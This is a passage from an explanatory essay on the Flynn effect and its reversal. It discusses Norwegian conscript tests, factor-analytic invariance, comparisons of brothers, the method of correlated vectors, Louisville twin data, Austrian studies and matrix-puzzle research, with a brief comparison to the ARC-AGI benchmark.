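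Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) examined the three tests separately in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*. They found that the overall rise lasted until 1993 and came mainly from matrices, while the decline came from words and arithmetic. The charts run from 1957 to 2008, according to descriptions on the forum of RiotIQ, an online IQ test, and in the blogger Cremieux's *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*.

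| Test | Changes to the test | Until 1993 | 1993 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | None | Large rise | Roughly level |
| Word Similarities | None | Modest rise | Fall |
| Arithmetic | New content in 1963, multiple choice in the early 1990s | Slight rise | Fall to below the 1957 level |

All three tests depend positively on *g*, so a change in *g* alone would move their scores in the same direction. Between 1957 and 2008, however, scores rose on Figures, the matrices test, and fell on arithmetic. The armed forces revised only the arithmetic test, so comparing the other two is safer. After 1993, scores fell on Word Similarities and stayed level on Figures, although a fall in *g* should have lowered both.

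Even this comparison has a weakness, because the test has only 36 puzzles. As more men approach the top score, scores have less room to rise, which could partly explain why they were flat after 1993.

### Adding the year to the model

Nordmo and colleagues used two forms of factor analysis, including multi-group factor analysis, which compares loadings and intercepts across cohorts. According to Cremieux, the loadings changed over the years, and the model's fit was unacceptable whenever the researchers constrained the intercepts to be equal. The tests' reliability (how free their scores are from random error) also showed trends over time, so strict invariance did not hold either.

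The other form was a multiple indicator multiple cause (MIMIC) model. The indicators are the subtests, and the causes are outside variables that may affect the factor behind them, in this case the year of testing. Rather than fit the factor model to each cohort, the analyst puts all the men into one model and adds the year as a variable. In its simplest form it has two equations:

*g* = a × year + remainder

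subtest score = intercept + loading × *g* + b × year + remainder

The coefficient a is the yearly change in average *g*. Each subtest also has its own b, which is the yearly change in the score expected from men with the same *g*. If every b is zero, the intercepts are equal across the whole period. Any other value of b is the uniform bias that Wicherts and colleagues found, building up year by year. The earlier equation for the gain between two cohorts then becomes:

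yearly trend = loading × a + b

Suppose a subtest has a loading of 0.7 on *g*, and its average rises by 0.03 standard deviations a year while *g* rises by 0.01. The rise in *g* then accounts for 0.007 of the yearly gain, and the direct effect of the year accounts for the other 0.023.

Each form of analysis makes up for a weakness in the other. A simple MIMIC model assumes that loadings stay the same, so it would miss a subtest becoming a poorer measure of *g*. The multi-group form can detect that change, but it treats 1957, 1958 and 1993 as separate groups with no order. The MIMIC model uses the order of the years, provided the analyst does not fit one straight line to both a rise and a fall. Separate slopes before and after 1993, or a separate coefficient for each year, would avoid this.

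From the two analyses, Nordmo and colleagues concluded that the gains before 1993 did not translate uniformly into a rise in general mental ability, their name for the general factor. They attributed the later losses in words and arithmetic to specific abilities rather than to a fall in that factor. They thought changes in the properties of the tests also contributed.

### How much three scores can reveal

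A battery of three tests is very small for this purpose. If the model uses only the three total scores, it fits any single cohort perfectly, because there are three correlations and three loadings to reproduce them. The loadings follow directly from the correlations. For matrices, for example,

loading² = (correlation with words × correlation with arithmetic) ÷ correlation between words and arithmetic

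Suppose that in one year matrices correlate at 0.4 with words and 0.5 with arithmetic, while words and arithmetic correlate at 0.6. The loadings are then 0.58 for matrices, 0.69 for words and 0.87 for arithmetic, and their products reproduce the three correlations exactly. If the same correlations were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 in a later year, one factor would still fit perfectly, with loadings of 0.91, 0.55 and 0.55. Any set of positive correlations would fit the model, apart from unusual combinations that require a loading above 1. A fourth test would have allowed a check of the single factor within each year, since there would be six correlations and only four loadings.

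All the evidence must therefore come from constraints across cohorts. The two invented years pass the test for the same factor pattern, which they could not have failed, but fail the test for equal loadings. Each additional cohort adds two constraints to the test for equal loadings and two to the test for equal intercepts. If every year from 1957 to 2008 is a separate group, each test has 102 constraints. The Norwegian data allow enough comparisons to test invariance, and the trends in the charts differ too much for its failure to be a trivial shift that only a huge sample could detect.

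Changes in *g* itself are harder to identify, because the three subtest averages are again too few to separate them from changes in particular skills. In an invented example for the years after the peak, the loadings are 0.7 for matrices and words and 0.8 for arithmetic. Average scores fall by 0.21 standard deviations on words and 0.24 on arithmetic, and do not change on matrices. These averages could mean that *g* stayed the same while men lost ground in two particular skills, or that *g* fell by 0.3 while men made a separate gain of 0.21 on matrices.

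A preference for the fewest direct effects would favour the fall in *g*, because it needs only one. But knowledge of the tests makes two local declines more plausible. Young men in 2008 would understandably struggle with vocabulary chosen in 1954, whereas a fall in *g* would require an unrelated gain on matrices to cancel it year after year, which is possible because matrices scores had been rising for decades. Without knowledge of the tests, the choice of anchor could produce almost any history of Norwegian intelligence. With matrices as the anchor, *g* rose a great deal and then levelled off, but with arithmetic as the anchor, it barely rose before it fell.

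Nordmo and colleagues therefore have good grounds to deny that changes in *g* alone produced the rise or the decline. It is less certain whether *g* changed at all. Three subtests cannot establish Cremieux's much stronger claim that the population's intelligence has hardly changed beyond what demographic shifts would predict. The factor the subtests share may also differ from the *g* of a broader battery, since two of them require reading and draw on what schools teach.

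### Comparing brothers

Other Norwegian researchers have studied what caused the trend. If the mix of families changes, average scores can change even when children develop as they did before. Some writers argue that people with lower IQs have more children and pass on genes that lower the average. Immigration could also change the mix. Another hypothesis attributes the Flynn effect to a decline in marriages between relatives, because inbreeding may lower IQ.

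Brothers make it possible to test these explanations. A man's score can be written as a sum:

score = effect of family + effect of birth year + effect of birth order + remainder

Subtracting one brother's score from the other's removes the family term, which covers the parents' genes, their origins and anything about the home that did not change. If only the mix of families had changed, brothers born ten years apart would differ on average by no more than the effect of birth order. A change in young men's environment would instead make the difference between brothers follow the national trend.

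Birth order complicates the comparison because younger brothers tend to score slightly lower. Suppose that being the younger brother lowers a score by 2 points on average, whatever the age gap, and that the national average is falling by 0.2 points a year. Brothers two years apart should then differ by 2.4 points, and brothers ten years apart by 4 points. The difference grows with the age gap at the same rate as the national decline, because birth order adds the same 2 points at every age gap.

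*The Flynn Effect in Families* reports such an analysis for men born between 1950 and 1985. The younger brother's disadvantage shrank with a wider age gap when national scores were rising, and grew with a wider gap when they were falling. Among men born in the early 1960s, whose national average was flat, the age gap made essentially no difference. The slopes among brothers were similar to the national ones in all three periods, which would not be expected if a decline in inbreeding had caused the national trends.

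In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) extended the comparison to men born from 1962 to 1991 and recovered the full rise, turning point and decline from differences within families. The turning point came with men born around 1975, who reached the draft board at about the time of the 1993 peak. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), they point out that the same pattern appears among full brothers, which rules out a genetic explanation.

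Other evidence from the register weakens the fertility argument. In the youngest cohorts, the correlation between a man's IQ and the number of children in his family had fallen almost to zero. Among more than 100,000 fathers whose sons also went before the draft board, those with higher IQs had very slightly more children, with a correlation of about 0.02. This sample excludes childless men, but the brother comparison does not depend on it.

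The shift towards smaller families did account for about 20% of the rise in scores between the men born in 1938–1940 and those born in the early 1950s. Neither brother study includes men born before 1950, so the evidence against changes in the mix of families as an explanation covers only the later part of the series. That evidence also comes only from families with at least two sons. Because the decline was steeper in small families than in large ones, brothers are an imperfect guide to its exact size in the whole population.

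### Environmental causes and particular skills

The results from brothers, which point to environmental causes, are compatible with those of Nordmo and colleagues, which indicate that general ability did not drive the change in scores. An environmental cause need not act on every ability at once. Cremieux treats the two sets of results as incompatible, and lists education, technology and nutrition among the common explanations that the failure of invariance has ruled out, but this does not follow.

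Two brothers of equal general ability might be tested ten years apart, one in 1993 and the other in 2003. The younger has done most of his arithmetic on a calculator and has never seen some of the words in the synonym test. He solves as many matrices as his brother but fewer arithmetic and vocabulary questions, so his overall grade is lower. In a comparison of brothers, this counts as an environmental decline, while in a MIMIC model it appears as direct effects of the test year on the arithmetic and vocabulary subtests. Both methods describe the same change, but the first identifies the kind of cause and the second identifies the abilities affected.

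The proposed explanations for the Norwegian decline are of this local kind. RiotIQ reports that Nordmo and colleagues suspect the old test's language has become antiquated and that Norwegian schools have moved from calculation by hand towards mathematical concepts. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites research by Storsve and colleagues, who similarly blamed digital tools and outdated vocabulary, not immigration. None of these causes has been isolated. Comparing brothers cannot show which is responsible, because anything that affects a whole cohort, including the ageing of the test, can also make an older brother's score differ from a younger one's.

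Many researchers who use the combined grade cannot see any of this. Norwegian registers link the grade to education, health and other parts of men's lives, but researchers who study these links often receive only the stanine. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, for example, had no raw scores, and avoids the word "intelligence" because it did not model a general factor. A man who scored 5 in 1960 and another who scored 5 in 2005 may have reached that grade with quite different strengths. Nordmo and colleagues warn against using the grades to follow people over time without allowing for changes in the tests.

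The declines in words and arithmetic may also differ in how much real ability was lost. If schools spend less time on calculation by hand, young men have probably become worse at it, and the lower arithmetic scores reflect a real loss even if their grasp of mathematical concepts has improved. But young men may know as many words as their fathers did, only different ones, if the vocabulary questions are merely out of date. A model of the three totals would show a direct effect of the year in both cases. Answers to individual questions could help to distinguish a loss of vocabulary from a change in usage, since a loss should affect most of the words in the test, while a change in usage should affect mainly the dated ones.

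## Louisville children and the dispute over whether the gains are hollow

The Norwegian draft board used only three subtests, too few to separate a change in *g* from changes in particular skills. The Wechsler tests have ten or more, and long before anyone tested them for invariance, psychologists used them for a simpler check. If a rise in *g* caused the gains, scores should have risen most on the subtests with the highest loadings on *g*.

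### Correlating gains with loadings

Jensen's method of correlated vectors reduces this check to one number, the correlation between the subtests' *g* loadings and their gains in standard deviations. Each subtest counts as one observation, however many people took it. Researchers call a positive correlation a Jensen effect and usually read it as a sign that the gains are on *g*.

The table applies the method to three invented subtests. Case 1 uses the gains from the earlier examples.

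| Subtest | Loading on *g* | Gain in case 1 | Gain in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with the loadings | | 0.99 | −0.65 |

In case 1, the loadings differ from their average by 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the gains differ from their average by 0.52, −0.08 and −0.43. Multiplying each loading's difference by the matching gain's difference and adding the products gives 0.095. The squared differences add up to 0.02 for the loadings and 0.46 for the gains. Dividing 0.095 by the square root of the product of these two sums gives a correlation of 0.99.

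Both correlations are misleading. The correlation in case 1 is almost perfect, yet the test of equal intercepts showed that no single rise in *g* can explain the gains. In case 2, *g* rose by half a standard deviation, which added 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 to the three subtests, and subtest C also became easier by 0.20. The rise in *g* produced 84% of the total gain, but the correlation is strongly negative.

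### Results with opposite signs

The debate over real data grew out of arguments about average IQ differences between ethnic groups, but the statistical question does not depend on those arguments. Rushton (1999) ran a principal components analysis, which finds columns of numbers that vary together, and reported that gains on the WISC-R and WISC-III clustered apart from the *g* loadings. Rushton and Jensen (2010) later reported an average correlation of −0.33 between gains and *g* loadings on 11 WISC subtests.

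Flynn reanalysed Rushton's data, ranking the subtests by their correlation with Raven's matrices instead of their loadings in the Wechsler battery, and the relationship with the gains became positive. Colom, Juan-Espinosa and García (2001), in *The secular increase in test scores is a "Jensen effect"*, argued that Rushton's conclusion held for crystallised tests but not for fluid ones. In their data from the Differential Aptitude Tests in Spain, gains between the 1970s and 1995 correlated at +0.71 with the loadings (p = 0.022).

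*Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2013) combined the available studies with at least seven subtests. Five papers supplied 11 correlations between g loadings and score gains, from a total of 16,663 people, and the estimated true correlation was −0.38. Te Nijenhuis (2014) notes that this is the value after statistical corrections, which in this kind of meta-analysis usually make a correlation stronger than the one observed. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier had earlier reported small to modest negative correlations in two Dutch school batteries in *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*. *The Flynn effect, group differences, and g loadings* (2013) added American and Dutch data sets with a small negative correlation on average. Armstrong and Woodley say most studies found either no correlation or a mildly negative one.

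A correlation of −0.38 is weak, since it means that loadings account for only about 14% of the variation in gains between subtests. Each study also has few observations. With 11 subtests, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.60 in either direction to pass the usual significance test, however many people are tested.

The opposite signs probably reflect a disagreement about which tests measure *g* best. *More than just 1 g* points out that fluid ability is usually the broad ability most closely related to *g*, but the individual subtests with the highest *g* loadings are usually crystallised ones. Both can be true because a subtest's *g* loading is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on *g*. Suppose fluid ability loads at 0.95 on *g* and crystallised ability at 0.85. A matrices subtest that loads at 0.65 on fluid ability then has a *g* loading of 0.62,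 while a vocabulary subtest that loads at 0.90 on crystallised ability has a *g* loading of 0.77. Scores have risen more on fluid tests, so the correlation with gains tends to be negative when subtests are ranked by their own *g* loadings and positive when they are ranked by closeness to Raven's.

### What the correlation cannot detect

Ashton and Lee examined the method itself in 2005, and the blogger Dienekes (2005) quotes their conclusions in *Method of correlated vectors demolished*. The two columns may be uncorrelated even when a variable is very strongly related to *g*. In case 2, for example, an extra influence on one subtest reversed the sign. The loadings also depend on which subtests are in the battery. Adding four more verbal subtests would pull the general factor towards verbal ability and raise the loading of vocabulary without changing anyone's gains. Jensen knew of this problem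 and recommended batteries with a balanced mix of subtests.

The method does work when the variable is related to *g* and to nothing else that affects the subtests. Even then, in the passage Dienekes quotes, Ashton and Lee warn that a very high correlation does not rule out a weak association with *g*. Multiplying all the gains by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. If *g* rose by a hundredth of a standard deviation and nothing else changed, the gains on the three invented subtests would be 0.008, 0.007 and 0.006, and they would correlate perfectly with the loadings, as would gains a hundred times larger.

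Wicherts (2017), in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, tested a version of the method that treats single questions, not subtests, as the observations. He compared one group's answers to the 60 puzzles of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices with another group's answers to 60 questions about either anxiety and anger or personality. The method still indicated that the groups differed in *g*, although the second group had not taken an intelligence test. This result applies directly only to single questions, but the subtest version has the same weakness because it assumes measurement invariance and cannot test it. Wicherts and colleagues considered measurement invariance a more fundamental question than whether gains are related to *g*, and they tested it directly.

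The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence about whether average *g* rose. They still reflect a real pattern in the Wechsler tests, where scores have often risen less on subtests with high *g* loadings, many of them verbal, than on the others.

### The Louisville twins

Giangrande and colleagues examined this pattern with data from the Louisville Twin Study, a longitudinal study that tested twins from the Louisville, Kentucky, area between 1957 and 1999. They analyzed 3,844 test sessions from 1,187 twins at ages 7, 8, 9, 12 and 15, and 87% of the children took a test at two or more ages. The children took the WISC, the WISC-R or the WISC-III, and some took more than one edition as they grew up. About 90% were White, a higher share than in the city as a whole. The researchers did not examine genetic effects in this analysis, but they adjusted the standard errors because family members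 tend to have similar scores.

The data allowed researchers to combine the two usual ways of detecting the Flynn effect, which are to compare children born in different years who took the same edition of the test, and children born in the same year who took different editions. Later-born children mostly took newer editions, so the effects of birth year and edition are difficult to separate. The analysis relies on scores rising gradually while an edition is in use and dropping when a new one replaces it. Because these rises and drops largely cancel out, the average IQ across the study was 100.65.

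Giangrande and colleagues first fitted a separate growth curve to each score, allowing for the child's age. Full-scale IQ rose by 3.05 points per decade of birth, and each new edition of the test lowered it by 3.5 to 5.9 points, depending on age. Verbal IQ rose by 3.12 points a decade and performance IQ, the total for the mostly non-verbal subtests, by 2.93, but the standard errors were about 0.8, so these rates are indistinguishable. New editions lowered performance IQ more than verbal IQ at every age except 15, so the larger gain usually found on fluid tests appeared when comparing editions but not when comparing birth dates.

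The individual subtests differed much more. Scores on Coding, in which children quickly copy symbols that match numbers or shapes, rose 1.04 scaled points a decade. Subtest scores have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 15 for IQ, so this gain equals 5.2 IQ points a decade. Vocabulary scores rose 0.21 scaled points a decade, which is compatible with no change. At ages 12 and 15, children scored higher on Digit Span, a test of memory for numbers, when they took a newer edition. Tougher norms should have lowered their scores, but Giangrande and colleagues suggest that changes in the test's content may have made it easier.

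### Direct effects on eight of eleven subtests

Giangrande and colleagues extended the growth curve into a MIMIC model to relate these gains to *g*. The model estimates the trend in *g* and any further trend on a particular subtest. One general factor underlay all 11 subtests at each age. Their base model had no direct effects, so birth date and edition could influence a subtest only through *g*.

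In this model, *g* rose by 3.10 IQ points a decade. The study converted the coefficient of 0.31 (standard error 0.09) at ten IQ points per unit, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 4.9 points. The two changes of edition together lowered *g* by 10.84 points. The oldest and newest editions appeared 42 years apart, so the drop works out to about 2.6 points a decade, close to the estimate from birth dates.

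They then fitted the model 11 more times, each time allowing one subtest to have direct effects of birth date and edition. The table gives these effects in scaled points, alongside the gains from the separate growth curves. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Subtest | Scale | Gain per decade on its own | Direct effect of birth date, per decade | Direct effect of each new edition |
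|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Verbal | 0.21 | −0.65* | 1.10* |
| Information | Verbal | 0.40 | −0.38* | 0.92* |
| Similarities | Verbal | 0.72* | −0.22* | −0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Verbal | 0.33 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Digit Span | Verbal | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.37* |
| Comprehension | Verbal | 1.00* | 0.15 | −0.16 |
| Object Assembly | Performance | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Block Design | Performance | 0.53* | 0.21 | −0.47* |
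| Picture Completion | Performance | −0.15 | 0.23* | −0.52* |
| Picture Arrangement | Performance | 0.89* | 0.64* | −1.03* |
| Coding | Performance | 1.04* | 0.65* | −0.35 |

A negative effect of birth date means a subtest gained less than predicted from its *g* loading and the rise in *g*. Vocabulary fell short of its prediction by 0.65 scaled points (3.25 IQ points) a decade, and Coding exceeded its prediction by the same amount. The signs have the opposite meaning for the effects of a new edition, because scores should drop when one arrives. A positive effect there means scores dropped less than expected.

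Eight of the 11 subtests showed at least one significant direct effect. Birth date had a significant effect on six of them, and only edition did on the other two, Digit Span and Block Design. The deviations matched the division between the verbal and performance scales fairly closely. Four of the five performance subtests gained more than predicted, and the clearest shortfalls were on verbal subtests. Giangrande and colleagues call the deviations modest overall and conclude that the gains were not strictly proportional to the loadings.

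### Why the latent gain cannot settle the matter

The one-factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of about 0.62 against a conventional minimum of 0.95. Two other fit indices were also well outside the usual limits, and a third was slightly outside. Giangrande and colleagues point out that these cutoffs are unreliable for such complex models, but they think a single factor is probably too simple for the WISC, whose subtests form verbal and performance groups. The growth curves for single scores fitted very well.

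The results for Picture Completion also seem inconsistent. The subtest showed no gain on its own (−0.15 a decade), but its direct effect suggests it gained more than the rise in *g* predicts. The two analyses treat age and edition differently, so their numbers need not match exactly, but it is still hard to see how a subtest that did not gain could have outpaced a rising *g*.

Even a well-fitting base model would have a more basic limitation. By ruling out direct effects, it has to attribute any improvement the subtests share, on average, to *g*. In an invented example, 11 subtests all have loadings of 0.7. *g* does not change, and neither do scores on the six verbal subtests, but practice raises the five performance subtests by 0.6 standard deviations. With all 11 as anchors, the formula for the rise in latent mean gives

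(5 × 0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (11 × 0.7²) = 0.39

The analyst would therefore report a rise in *g* of about 6 IQ points when none occurred.

Fitting one direct effect at a time does not correct this. If the analyst tests a verbal subtest and uses the other ten as anchors, the estimated rise in *g* is 0.43, which predicts a gain of 0.30 on that subtest. The actual gain is zero, so the direct effect is −0.30. For a performance subtest, the same calculation gives +0.36. The results would resemble those from Louisville, with a clear rise in *g*, shortfalls on verbal subtests and excess gains on performance subtests. But the same scores could come from a real rise of 0.86 in *g* if the verbal subtests had become harder.

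Each of Giangrande and colleagues' 11 models tested one subtest for direct effects and assumed that the other ten had none, although most subtests did show direct effects when tested. They acknowledge that this does not isolate each subtest's effects. Estimating all the effects together would not solve the problem, because there would be more unknowns than average gains. They also assumed, without testing it, that the loadings were the same across ages and cohorts, and they could not look for changes in difficulty because they had no answers to individual questions. The Louisville data are good evidence that scores rose by about three points a decade and that a rise in *g* cannot explain all of it, but they don't show how much *g* rose, if at all.

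### Whether gains off *g* are hollow

In a Cambridge lecture, *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, Flynn described the underlying puzzle of how intelligence could be "both one and many". Factor analysis links the Wechsler subtests through a general factor, *g*, yet scores on the subtests rise independently of one another over time.

Jensen called the gains "hollow" because the subtests with the highest *g* loadings had not gained the most. According to Rushton and Jensen, he distinguished gains in IQ from gains in *g*, and so predicted that rising scores would have no significant effect on intelligence in the real world. They also note that tests become less *g*-loaded as people grow familiar with them or train for them, so practice could raise scores without much wider benefit.

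*Do Non-g Gains from the Flynn Effect Matter?* (2025), on the website of the online test RiotIQ, gives a milder version of the argument. IQ is correlated with school achievement and career success mainly because it measures *g*, and narrower abilities add less to the predictions. Non-*g* gains would therefore probably do less for people's schooling and careers than equal gains in *g*. The article accepts that this does not matter to someone who cares only whether people can solve abstract problems.

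But those predictions compare people of the same generation, so they are a weak guide to what happens when a whole generation improves. In a country where nearly everyone reads well, differences in reading skill might add little to a prediction from *g*, even if the spread of literacy had done a lot for the country.

In *The g beyond Spearman's g*, Flynn, te Nijenhuis and Metzen (2014) applied Jensen's method to conditions that lower scores: iodine deficiency, prenatal cocaine exposure, fetal alcohol syndrome and traumatic brain injury. Te Nijenhuis was also an author of the meta-analysis that had found the correlation of −0.38. They took the differences in subtest scores between healthy and affected people and correlated them with the *g* loadings. The deficits did not track *g* closely either, yet nobody considers them hollow. Giangrande and colleagues agree that gains can matter for the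 same reason that these losses do.

The comparison refutes the general rule that a change in scores is unimportant if it does not follow *g*, but it does not show that the Flynn effect resembles recovery from iodine deficiency. A change that does not follow the *g* loadings can come from a blow to the head, which affects the person, or from familiarity with a type of puzzle, which may affect little except the score. The comparison also casts more doubt on the method of correlated vectors. If the method finds no sign of *g* in the effects of a brain injury, the injury may have spared *g*, or the method may have missed a real loss.

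Giangrande and colleagues, including the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, also argue that *g* is a useful statistical index but that equating it with intelligence is a mistake. It need not be a faculty that people use to solve problems, and a society could get better at many kinds of thinking without improving in the proportions that the *g* loadings predict.

They cite mutualism, a model that van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, as an alternative to a single general ability. In this model, separate abilities help each other to develop. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of a mathematics lesson, and reasoning learned in mathematics helps with difficult texts. Tests then correlate positively even though no common ability lies behind them. In the model's simplest form, each ability eventually settles at the level

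ability = its own limit + sum of (help × level of each other ability)

Suppose there are three abilities, and a one-point rise in any of them directly adds 0.2 to each of the others. If better schooling raises the limit of one by 0.5, that ability rises by 0.56 and the other two by 0.14 each. An analyst could still extract a general factor from the tests and would find that the gains were not proportional to the tests' loadings on it. But people would be better at all three abilities, and the gains could not have missed a general ability because none would exist.

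The Louisville data do not test mutualism against *g*, but Giangrande and colleagues need only show that mutualism is equally plausible and fits unequal gains. Their argument succeeds against the claim that only a gain in *g* can be a gain in ability. It can't support the claim that general intelligence rose by three points a decade, because mutualism does not include the single quantity that claim requires. Jensen's prediction about life outside the tests also remains a separate empirical question.

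### Austrian tests and the specialisation hypothesis

Giangrande and colleagues think increasing specialisation may explain why the subtests gained by different amounts. As societies become richer and more complex, they reward people for training in particular fields. Better conditions raise ability in general, but some abilities get more encouragement than others. If people increasingly specialise in different things, the correlations between scores on different tests, known as the positive manifold, should also weaken. Several Austrian studies look for this weakening.

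Oberleiter, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*, compared two samples from the general population, 1,267 people in all, tested in 2005 and 2024. Scores rose on all six subscales, by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations, while R², the study's index of how well one factor accounts for the subscales, fell by 0.037 to 0.066.

Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024, *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*) analysed scores from 1,392 people across three standardisations of the same kind of battery, which covers number series, word problems, mental rotation, memory, word meanings and analogies. The largest gain was 0.91 standard deviations, on number series. R² fell from 0.908 in 2005 to 0.901 in 2011 and 0.892 in 2018, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and they call the evidence tentative. The study is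 not fully independent of the other one because both start from the battery's original standardisation.

They also measured the difference between each person's standardised numerical and verbal scores. The average absolute difference rose from 0.598 to 0.667. This is largely the same evidence again, because a person's two scores differ more when the abilities correlate less. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the change corresponds to a fall in the correlation from about 0.72 to 0.65. With only 286 people in the last sample, a fall of that size could be due to chance.

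The samples also differed in education, with 34% of people in the 2005 sample and 58% in the 2018 sample holding a university degree or the qualification to enter university. Part of this increase reflects the spread of education in Austria, but a shift that large in 13 years makes it risky to assume that either the gains or the weaker correlations hold for the whole population. Andrzejewski and colleagues warn against taking the largest gains at face value.

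*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found no systematic change in the strength of the general factor among 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers who passed selection between 1992 and 2016. Scores rose on all 12 subtests between 1992 and 2007, though not all the gains were significant. Its researchers suggest that such able people may already have been specialised. The sample is also too small to detect a modest change, and selection distorts its correlations. Choosing people for their overall ability lowers the correlations between subtests among those who pass, because a candidate who is weak on one subtest usually needs to be strong on another.

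### Weaker correlations and the average of *g*

Even a well-established weakening of the positive manifold would say nothing definite about the average level of *g*. For two subtests with the same loading and the same residual variance, the correlation is

correlation = loading² × variance of *g* ÷ (loading² × variance of *g* + residual variance)

The average of *g* does not appear in this equation. If two tests each have a loading of 0.7 and a residual variance of 0.51, and *g* has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.49. If the variance of *g* falls to 0.8, the correlation drops to 0.43, although the loadings are the same.

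In Austria, Oberleiter and colleagues found the largest gains among people with low scores. Gains of that kind narrow the spread of ability, which may have weakened the correlations without any increase in specialisation.

The invariance checks in these studies do not fill this gap. Andrzejewski and colleagues tested whether the questions within each subscale worked the same way in 2011 and 2018, and found that they did. They left out 2005 because they lacked answers to individual questions from that year. Their result supports comparing average numerical reasoning or average memory, but it does not test whether the six subscales have the same intercepts and loadings on *g* in each cohort.

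Both Austrian groups explain specialisation with the decathlon. Athletes who do well in one event tend to do well in others, so the ten events have a general factor. An athlete who concentrates on the high jump may gain points overall at first, but their high jump results become a poorer guide to their results in other events. The correlations between events weaken only if different athletes concentrate on different events, not if they all train for the high jump and improve equally.

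On IQ tests, too, unequal gains across subtests and weaker correlations between them can occur separately. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* describes a form of specialisation in which all abilities change by the same amount on average while people's individual profiles become more uneven. That would weaken the correlations without producing unequal gains like those in Louisville. If schools instead taught every child the same new skill, scores would rise more on some subtests than on others, but the correlations could stay as strong as before.

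## Puzzle tests meant to resist learning: matrices for people, ARC-AGI for machines

Raven's matrices show some of the largest gains of any test, including among the Norwegian conscripts. Psychologists had long thought that culture and schooling barely affected scores, because the puzzles contain only abstract figures. A parallel case in AI is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the software engineer François Chollet designed so that stored knowledge would help little. The best AI score on the second test in the series rose from about 3% to 84.6% in nine months. In both cases, the test-takers may have learned something that the designers thought nobody could learn in advance.

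### Two matrices and one rule

Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, proposed that later generations became better at finding similarities that are not apparent on the surface. The paper treats a matrix puzzle as an analogy, in which the test-taker has to match the parts of one row to the parts of the next. This is easy if the matching parts look alike or sit in the same place, and hard if they share only a role. Flynn recommended the paper in his 2012 book, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fox and Mitchum on the Flynn Effect and how it works* (2012).

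Two invented puzzles show the difference. In each, the test-taker has to find the missing cell in the bottom row.

| Puzzle | Row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | circle | circle, cross | cross |
| 1 | Middle | cross | cross, square | square |
| 1 | Bottom | square | ? | circle |
| 2 | Top | circle, cross | cross, square | circle, square |
| 2 | Middle | star, line | circle, star | circle, line |
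| 2 | Bottom | cross, line | line, square | ? |

In puzzle 1, the left and right cells add up to the middle one, so the answer is a square and a circle. In puzzle 2, addition does not work, but every shape in a row appears in exactly two cells. The line in the bottom row already appears in two cells and the cross and the square in only one each, so the answer is a cross and a square. Someone who looks for the same shape in the same place will notice a circle in the right-hand cell of the first two rows and wrongly choose an answer that contains one.

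A circle or a star doesn't look like a "member of a pair", so the solver has to set aside the shapes' appearance and try out roles until one fits them all. The rule is familiar, and Fox and Mitchum point out that people use it to sort socks. It also solves puzzle 1, so a generation that learned to look for such rules would do better on puzzle 2 and about the same on puzzle 1. In item response theory terms, puzzle 2 would have become easier at the same level of general ability.

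### Which puzzles became easier

Fox and Mitchum sorted the rules in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a 36-puzzle version for able adults, into three levels by how dissimilar the corresponding objects are. At level 1, the objects share both appearance and position. At level 2 they share one of the two, as in puzzle 1, and at level 3 they share neither, as in puzzle 2. Fox and Mitchum predicted that later cohorts would gain most on the puzzles with the most dissimilar objects, and that the number of rules in a puzzle, another well-known source of difficulty, would be unrelated to the gains.

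The earlier cohort consisted of 2,256 young British adults born around 1940, most of them air force recruits, who took the test in about 1961. The later cohort combined five samples of university students born around 1990, with a total of 1,611 people from North America, the Netherlands and South Africa. Average pass rates were almost the same, at 60% and 63%. Both the number of rules and the level of dissimilarity predicted which puzzles each cohort found hard. But the change in pass rates between cohorts correlated at 0.60 with dissimilarity and only −0.10 with the number of rules, each controlling for the other. The link with dissimilarity held for each of the five later samples separately.

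Because the two groups had similar averages, this is a comparison of profiles, much like a test of invariance. The similar averages also limit what it can show, since a relative gain on some puzzles has to go with a relative loss on others when the totals are the same. The later students may have been better at abstract rules, or the recruits of 1961, who scored well for their time, may have been unusually good at concrete ones. The groups also differed in country, education and sex.

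A second study examined wrong answers, because a wrong option in a matrix puzzle can still satisfy one of two rules and so can show how far the person got. The participants, tested between 2008 and 2010, were 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 with an average age of 19. The older group averaged 10.8 correct answers out of 32 and the younger group 17.1. Among people with the same number of correct answers, the older ones had worked out more rules, as Fox and Mitchum predicted. Fox and Mitchum also predicted that the older people would have worked at a lower level of abstraction, but they scored slightly higher on that measure, and the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for the number of rules. Fox and Mitchum attribute the failed prediction to the test, which has few wrong options that could reveal the level of abstraction. The comparison is also complicated by age,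 since the groups differed by half a century of ageing as well as by generation.

### Series completion at the same age

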